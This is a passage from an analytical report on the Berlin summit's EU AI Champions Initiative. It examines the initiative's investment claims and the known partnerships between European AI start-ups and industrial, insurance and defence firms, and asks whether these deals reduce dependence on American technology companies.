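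Germany and France have since prepared a joint position for the EU negotiations. In July, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) described it as combining greater independence with open markets and trusted foreign partners, which makes it softer than ESTIA's demands.

Orange belongs to ESTIA and owns half of Bleu, a cloud that runs on Microsoft software. ESTIA's definition of sovereignty, as Sopra Steria summarises it, covers who controls the cloud, where the data is and which laws apply. It does not require the software to be European, so Orange could support it and still sell Bleu as sovereign.

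## Partnerships of AI start-ups with industrial, insurance and defence companies

The EU AI Champions Initiative presented 18 partnerships at the summit and valued them at one billion euros. Press reports identify seven deals that probably belong to the 18, one of them only in part. Most of the seven pair a start-up with a large German company. By December 2026 only one, a radar satellite venture, was known to have won a contract worth more than a billion euros.

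### The coalition behind the partnerships

Jeannette zu Fürstenberg launched the initiative in February 2025, at Macron's AI summit in Paris. She heads the European business of General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm. She previously co-founded La Famiglia, a Berlin fund that merged with General Catalyst. The firm's European portfolio included about 90 companies, according to Sifted.

General Catalyst's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* (2025) justified the initiative by citing pressure on Europe's growth and competitiveness. The initiative is meant to get established companies to work with technology suppliers and use more AI in industries where Europe is already strong, such as manufacturing, energy and defence. A carmaker or insurer gets a supplier for a particular task, and the start-up gets revenue and a well-known customer as a reference.

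More than 60 companies founded the EU AI Champions Initiative. Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* lists Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Mercedes-Benz among them, along with the start-ups Mistral, Helsing, Black Forest Labs and Parloa. The initiative's website now reports over 110 member organisations, with a combined stock market value of more than 3 trillion dollars and 3.7 million jobs. These figures do not indicate how much the members will spend, since an organisation joins by filling in a form to express its support.

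The initiative also lobbies. In an open letter, its supporters asked the European Commission to delay key duties under the AI Act, the EU's AI law, by two years. The signatories included the heads of Mercedes-Benz, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Parloa and the Berlin start-up Spread AI. Blankertz reported that German and French officials at the summit strongly supported a simplification agenda that included a 12-month delay. A photograph in the ZDF article by Neuhann, in *KI*, shows Merz and Macron with zu Fürstenberg at the initiative's meeting with investors. The coalition wanted something from its hosts, so it had a political as well as a commercial reason to arrive with a long list of deals.

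### From 150 billion to one billion

News outlets differed widely in how firmly they described the initiative's 150 billion euros over five years. Fortune used the word "earmarked", while Euronews (2025) wrote that a group of 20 corporations, firms and start-ups had backed a plan to invest the money. Valve World Expo's *EU AI Champions Initiative launched* was the most cautious, reporting that investors such as Blackstone and CVC had signalled their intention to invest *up to* 150 billion. If that wording is accurate, the investors could have spent far less without breaking their word.

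General Catalyst told Sifted that it wanted to invest 1 billion dollars a year in Europe. Over five years that would come to about 4.3 billion euros, or 3 percent of the 150 billion euros, so others would have to provide nearly all of the money.

If investors spread the 150 billion evenly, they would invest about 23 billion in the nine months between the Paris and Berlin summits. The initiative said it had mobilised 20 billion, so it was almost on schedule by its own count. However, "mobilised" could include investments that would have happened anyway. Mistral, for example, would probably have raised its money in September 2025 without any coalition. The initiative does not seem to have published which investments it counted or what it had contributed to them.

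It is also unclear how much of the billion announced in Berlin had been committed. Kerkmann and Bomke write that the projects "are intended to bundle" that sum. The initiative's website still had no list of the 18 deals in July 2026.

### Which deals are known

AFP links four deals to the 18 partnerships: SAP's with Mistral, and others involving Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and Allianz. Kerkmann and Bomke do not mention Siemens but describe three further deals, all in defence. They write that *many* of the summit's announcements came from participants in the initiative, so these three probably belong to the 18. At least 11 of the 18 remain unidentified.

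| Deal | Countries | State of the deal at the summit |
|---|---|---|
| SAP and Mistral | Germany, France | extension |
| Helsing and Mistral | Germany, France | extension of a February 2025 partnership |
| Rheinmetall, MBDA and Spread AI | Germany, France | both defence companies already used the technology |
| Black Forest Labs and Mercedes-Benz | Germany | Mercedes-Benz already used the technology |
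| Allianz and Parloa | Germany | apparently new |
| Iceye and Rheinmetall | Finland, Germany | joint venture founded earlier that month |
| Siemens and an unnamed partner | unknown | unknown |

The companies named no sum for any of these deals at the summit, as far as the reports show.

All six deals with known partners include a German company. Three are Franco-German, two are purely German, and one is German-Finnish. The count is slightly uncertain because of the missile maker MBDA, which has its head office near Paris but also a large German subsidiary. British, Italian and other European groups own it. If only the subsidiary is taking part, just two Franco-German deals remain, both with Mistral. The other 11 or 12 deals might change this pattern, but it fits the rest of the summit, where the traceable money was also German.

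### Image generation for Mercedes-Benz

Black Forest Labs, a start-up from Freiburg, develops models that generate and edit images. Such a model starts from random noise and changes it in many small steps until it becomes a picture that matches a written description. For editing, the user also supplies a picture, which the model uses as a reference while making the changes.

A carmaker's marketing department could photograph a car once in a studio, then use the model to place it on a coastal road or in a snowy city. This saves travel and location shoots, but someone still has to check the images because the model can make unrequested changes, such as altering the shape of a headlight. Designers can use the same technology to try variations of a sketch.

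The start-up announced on the fringes of the summit that Mercedes-Benz was using its models for marketing and design. The deal is an ordinary software purchase, for which Mercedes-Benz presumably pays licence or usage fees, though neither company published a price. It was more solid than most summit news because the models were already in use.

Robin Rombach, the head of Black Forest Labs, told Kerkmann and Bomke that the company would soon release a new model that could place two characters in a new scene, change their clothing or generate a website layout. The company released it as FLUX.2 a week after the summit, but the release does not show how much Mercedes-Benz uses the model.

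### AI agents on the phone at Allianz

Parloa, a Berlin start-up, sells insurers AI agents that talk to customers on the phone. At the summit, Allianz said it wanted such agents to handle standard enquiries, claims notifications and routine conversations. When a driver calls about a flat tyre, for example, the system turns speech into text, works out what the caller wants and checks the caller's identity against the insurer's records. It then asks for the location, opens a case and passes it to a breakdown service, or to an employee if the request is too unusual.

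The first deployments were at Allianz Partners, the group's travel insurance and assistance business, in Spain and the United Kingdom. Parloa's *Allianz Partners elevates CX with agentic AI; measures near-perfect reliability and accuracy* reports that the agents identified callers correctly in 99.3 percent of cases in user testing, which would mean about 700 errors in 100,000 calls. The percentage does not separate failures to recognise a genuine customer, which delay help a little, from the much worse error of accepting the wrong person, which may give away someone's personal data. The figure also comes from a test reported in the supplier's advertising, and performance may be lower with stressed callers beside a motorway.

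Allianz Partners plans to add countries, languages and kinds of insurance. Parloa did not publish how many calls its agents handle or the savings, so outsiders know the product is in use but cannot tell whether it matters much to a group of Allianz's size.

Allianz also works with AI suppliers other than Parloa. It already had 90 bots from Cognigy, another German company, and had reportedly just extended that contract. Two months after the summit, it announced a global partnership with the American AI company Anthropic. According to Allianz, the two are developing AI systems that, among other things, record every decision with its reasons and data sources. The announcement also cited a voice assistant at Allianz Partners that handles roadside assistance in several languages. This may well be the Parloa system, in which case Allianz promoted its partnership with Anthropic by citing a result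 of its partnership with Parloa.

### Military AI from Helsing and Mistral

Helsing, a defence company from Munich, makes strike drones that Ukraine has deployed and develops AI for electronic warfare on the Eurofighter jet. It announced its partnership with Mistral on 10 February 2025 at a summit in Paris. According to Helsing (2025), the two companies wanted to develop vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a plain-language instruction and produce an action, such as a change of course. An operator could tell a drone to fly along a river and report damaged bridges, without setting each waypoint by hand.

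In Berlin, the companies expanded the plan to include situational awareness, target recognition and the analysis of complex sensor data. They did not disclose who pays whom. They describe the work as joint development, so each may be paying its own engineers and hoping for orders from defence ministries.

As far as is known, the companies have not attributed any product to the extension. In April 2026, five months after the summit, Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) still described the partnership as the Paris announcement had, with a focus on vision-language-action models. This is only weak evidence that the project has stalled, because defence companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their work.

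Helsing presented Clarity, a battlefield AI platform, on 11 November 2026. It takes in data from sensors, drones, satellites and written reports, and uses hundreds of specialised AI agents to work out where an opponent's forces might be. Each assessment links to its evidence, and a human operator must check the assessment and approve any transfer to a weapon, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026).

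That is close to what Helsing and Mistral had promised, but the article does not mention Mistral and describes Helsing as the developer of the models. The platform might still use Mistral's technology. Helsing named no military customer and no date for entry into service, so in December 2026 the platform was on offer but had no known buyer. The German armed forces want to start introducing AI systems in 2027, which would make them an obvious candidate to be the first customer.

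### Faster approval for military equipment

Spread AI makes software for digital twins, which are virtual copies of machines or production processes that engineers update as the real ones change. Rheinmetall, the German arms manufacturer, and MBDA want to use the software to move equipment from design to production faster.

Much of the delay in such projects comes from paperwork. If a supplier stops making a cable for an armoured vehicle, engineers must find out which assemblies contain it, which requirements the replacement must meet and which tests to repeat. This information is often held in separate systems at the manufacturer, its suppliers and the authority that approves the vehicle. A digital twin links these records, so the software can list the affected parts and tests within minutes. Engineers still have to carry out the tests and get the authority to accept the results.

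This limits what the three companies can achieve on their own. They can shorten the search for information, but an approval authority that insists on paper files or has too few examiners will take as long as before. Spread AI's head, Robert Göbel, spoke of "clear decisions, fewer delays and better coordination" between authorities, contractors and users. The reports name no authority that had agreed to take part.

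Rheinmetall already used Spread AI's technology to keep equipment ready for operation, and MBDA used it to automate parts of its quality inspection. Both are therefore customers of the start-up and probably pay it. In Berlin they added the aim of a common basis for European defence development, but set no date or measurable target for it.

### Radar satellites from Neuss

The partnership between Rheinmetall and the Finnish company Iceye has produced by far the most results. Iceye operates synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites, which send radio pulses to the ground and record the echoes, so they can take pictures at night and through clouds.

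The name refers to a technique that replaces a huge antenna. The sharpness of an ordinary radar image depends on antenna length. At a distance of 600 kilometres, a 3-metre antenna using a wavelength of 3 centimetres would blur together objects less than about 6 kilometres apart (600 km × 0.03 m ÷ 3 m). As the satellite moves, however, it records echoes of the same spot from many positions along its orbit. A computer combines them as if they came from one antenna several kilometres long, and can then distinguish objects about a metre or two apart. Armies use such images to follow troop movements and find enemy positions.

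Rheinmetall and Iceye had been preparing their joint venture long before Germany and France announced the summit. They signed a memorandum of understanding on 8 May 2025, under which Rheinmetall would own 60 percent and Iceye 40 percent, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Rheinmetall and ICEYE to establish joint venture for satellite production*. ASDNews' *Rheinmetall and ICEYE Establish JV in Neuss* (2025) reports that they had founded the company in Neuss, near Düsseldorf, by 7 November. The venture was among the summit's announcements on 18 November.

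On 18 December 2025, Rheinmetall and ICEYE announced a contract with the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. It is worth about 1.7 billion euros gross, an average of 340 million a year, and runs until the end of 2030 with options to extend it (European Security & Defence, 2025). The Bundeswehr pays for images, their analysis and the operation of the system, while the joint venture keeps the satellites (Space & Defense, *Germany Awards Space-Based Intelligence Contract to Rheinmetall–ICEYE Joint Venture*). The main purpose is to protect the German brigade in Lithuania and NATO's eastern flank.

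Even if "gross" includes German value added tax of 19 percent, the contract's net value is about 1.43 billion euros, more than the billion the initiative reported for all 18 partnerships together. So the initiative cannot have counted the contract's full value. It may have counted only what the partners were spending on the factory, or nothing at all. The contract is also revenue for the joint venture, paid by German taxpayers, whereas the initiative spoke of investments.

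A contract of this size takes many months to prepare, so the summit can hardly have brought it about. But the deal does show what makes a partnership solid, since within eight months the two companies had a joint venture, a site and a paying customer. None of the other known partnerships has published anything comparable.

Production started somewhat later than planned. In May 2025 the partners expected to begin in the second quarter of 2026, and by the time of the contract the target was the third. Rheinmetall announced on 6 October 2026 that series production had begun. The factory is to make about 50 satellites a year, roughly the one per week Iceye had promised around the time of the summit. The Bundeswehr has secured exclusive access to some of the satellites, though trend.at's *Rheinmetall startet Serienproduktion von Weltraumsatelliten* (2026) had no figure for how many.

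FW MAG reported in June 2026 that the system would be ready for initial use by the end of 2026 and fully operational a year later. The first satellite from Neuss will not reach orbit until early 2027, so the Bundeswehr can meet the 2026 target only if it starts with satellites that Iceye already has in orbit, as FW MAG expected.

### Whether the deals strengthen American companies

Blankertz, who works for the anti-monopoly organisation Rebalance Now, thinks that a policy of helping European start-ups overlooks the power of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies have long invested in smaller ones, and Google alone has bought or invested in more than 6,000. Investors share in the profits and learn about the technology, so a European customer who tries to avoid Google by buying from a start-up it has invested in may still be helping Google.

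She does not say which of the start-ups in Berlin this applies to, and it is hard to find a clear case among the deals above. Microsoft invested 15 million euros in Mistral in 2024 but got less than one percent of the company. According to Chambers, General Catalyst led a 450-million-dollar round for Helsing that included the venture capital firms Accel, Lightspeed and Plural, none of which is a large technology company. SAP has made a strategic investment in Parloa, according to DBTA's *Parloa Expands SAP Partnership to Supercharge Customer Interactions With Agentic AI*, so some of the corporate money comes from Europe.

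American ownership is still considerable. General Catalyst has stakes in Mistral, Helsing, Black Forest Labs and Parloa, so an American investor profits from at least four of the six deals with known partners. The firm sells no cloud service and has no obvious interest in keeping its start-ups dependent on Google. But it will eventually have to sell its shares, either on the stock market or to a larger company, and large American technology companies can usually pay the most.

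Allianz was a customer of the German company Cognigy, its supplier before Parloa, when the Israeli software company NICE bought Cognigy in 2025. NICE is neither American nor one of the companies Blankertz names, but a Silicon Valley company could buy a German supplier in the same way. The risk of a foreign takeover is lower for Helsing, because the German government can block foreign purchases of defence companies. Even General Catalyst's investment round needed government approval.

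Her argument is stronger for what the start-ups buy. In a press release by Parloa, a Microsoft manager described the start-up's platform as "powered by Microsoft Azure AI". Part of what Allianz pays Parloa therefore probably goes to Microsoft, and an outage or a price increase at Microsoft would affect the insurer's callers. The satellites from Neuss have a similar weakness, because Rheinmetall plans to launch the first one on a rocket from the American company SpaceX. Small radar satellites last only a few years, so the joint venture will need to keep launching replacements to maintain its fleet. European rockets fly much less often than SpaceX's.

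The deals still have some value for digital sovereignty. If Allianz bought its phone agents directly from Microsoft, Microsoft would receive all the money and control the whole product. Buying from Parloa means that a European company keeps part of the revenue, builds up the expertise and could move to another cloud, though at some cost. Helsing's Clarity goes further because it runs on the customer's own computers.

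Black Forest Labs complicates Blankertz's argument in another way, because the Freiburg start-up counts Meta, an American technology giant, among its paying customers. Blankertz might answer that this gives Meta better products and makes it even harder to compete with. Both can be true, and a start-up that refused such customers would probably grow more slowly and have less to offer Mercedes-Benz.

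### Whether buyers choose the start-ups for their quality

Zu Fürstenberg says that industrial companies choose European AI start-ups because the start-ups are "among the best in the world", not because they are European. She has an obvious interest in this claim, since General Catalyst earns more if the start-ups have a reputation for quality. The claim can still be tested by checking who else buys from them and what the buyers say.

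There is good evidence that customers choose Black Forest Labs for its product rather than its European origin. Adobe, Samsung and Meta have no reason to prefer a European supplier, and Adobe and Meta develop their own image models, so they are unlikely to pay for a weaker product. The evidence for Parloa is also good. Its new business comes mainly from companies in the United States, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm that advised General Catalyst on its investment in Parloa. Allianz also cannot have chosen Parloa over more Cognigy bots because of origin if both products were German.

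Allianz's partnership with Anthropic supports half of zu Fürstenberg's claim, because it suggests that Allianz does look for quality and is willing to buy from Americans. But it weakens the other half, because it also means that Allianz did not find everything it wanted in Europe. Mistral, a founding member of the initiative, would have been the natural European candidate for this work. Ecosia left Mistral because its models were a year behind, which makes Mistral's position the least secure of the start-ups named here.

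The claim applies least well to the defence deals. Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf justified the work with Mistral by saying that Europe must develop its own technology "instead of creating new dependencies", and when he later promoted Clarity, he said that such a capability must be sovereign. The American company Palantir leads the market for this kind of software, and European governments want to rely less on individual suppliers. A defence ministry could reasonably choose Helsing over Palantir, even if Helsing's product is less proven in use, to be sure that nobody in Washington can switch the system off.

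Even Mercedes-Benz, which was buying software for advertising pictures, did not seem to share zu Fürstenberg's position. Its chief innovation officer, Katrin Lehmann, said that Europe needed more technological self-confidence and that the company wanted to contribute to it. This may only have been politeness at a summit on sovereignty. If Mercedes-Benz meant it, the start-up's origin influenced the purchase, so its sales to Meta and Samsung are better evidence of its quality than its sale to Mercedes-Benz.
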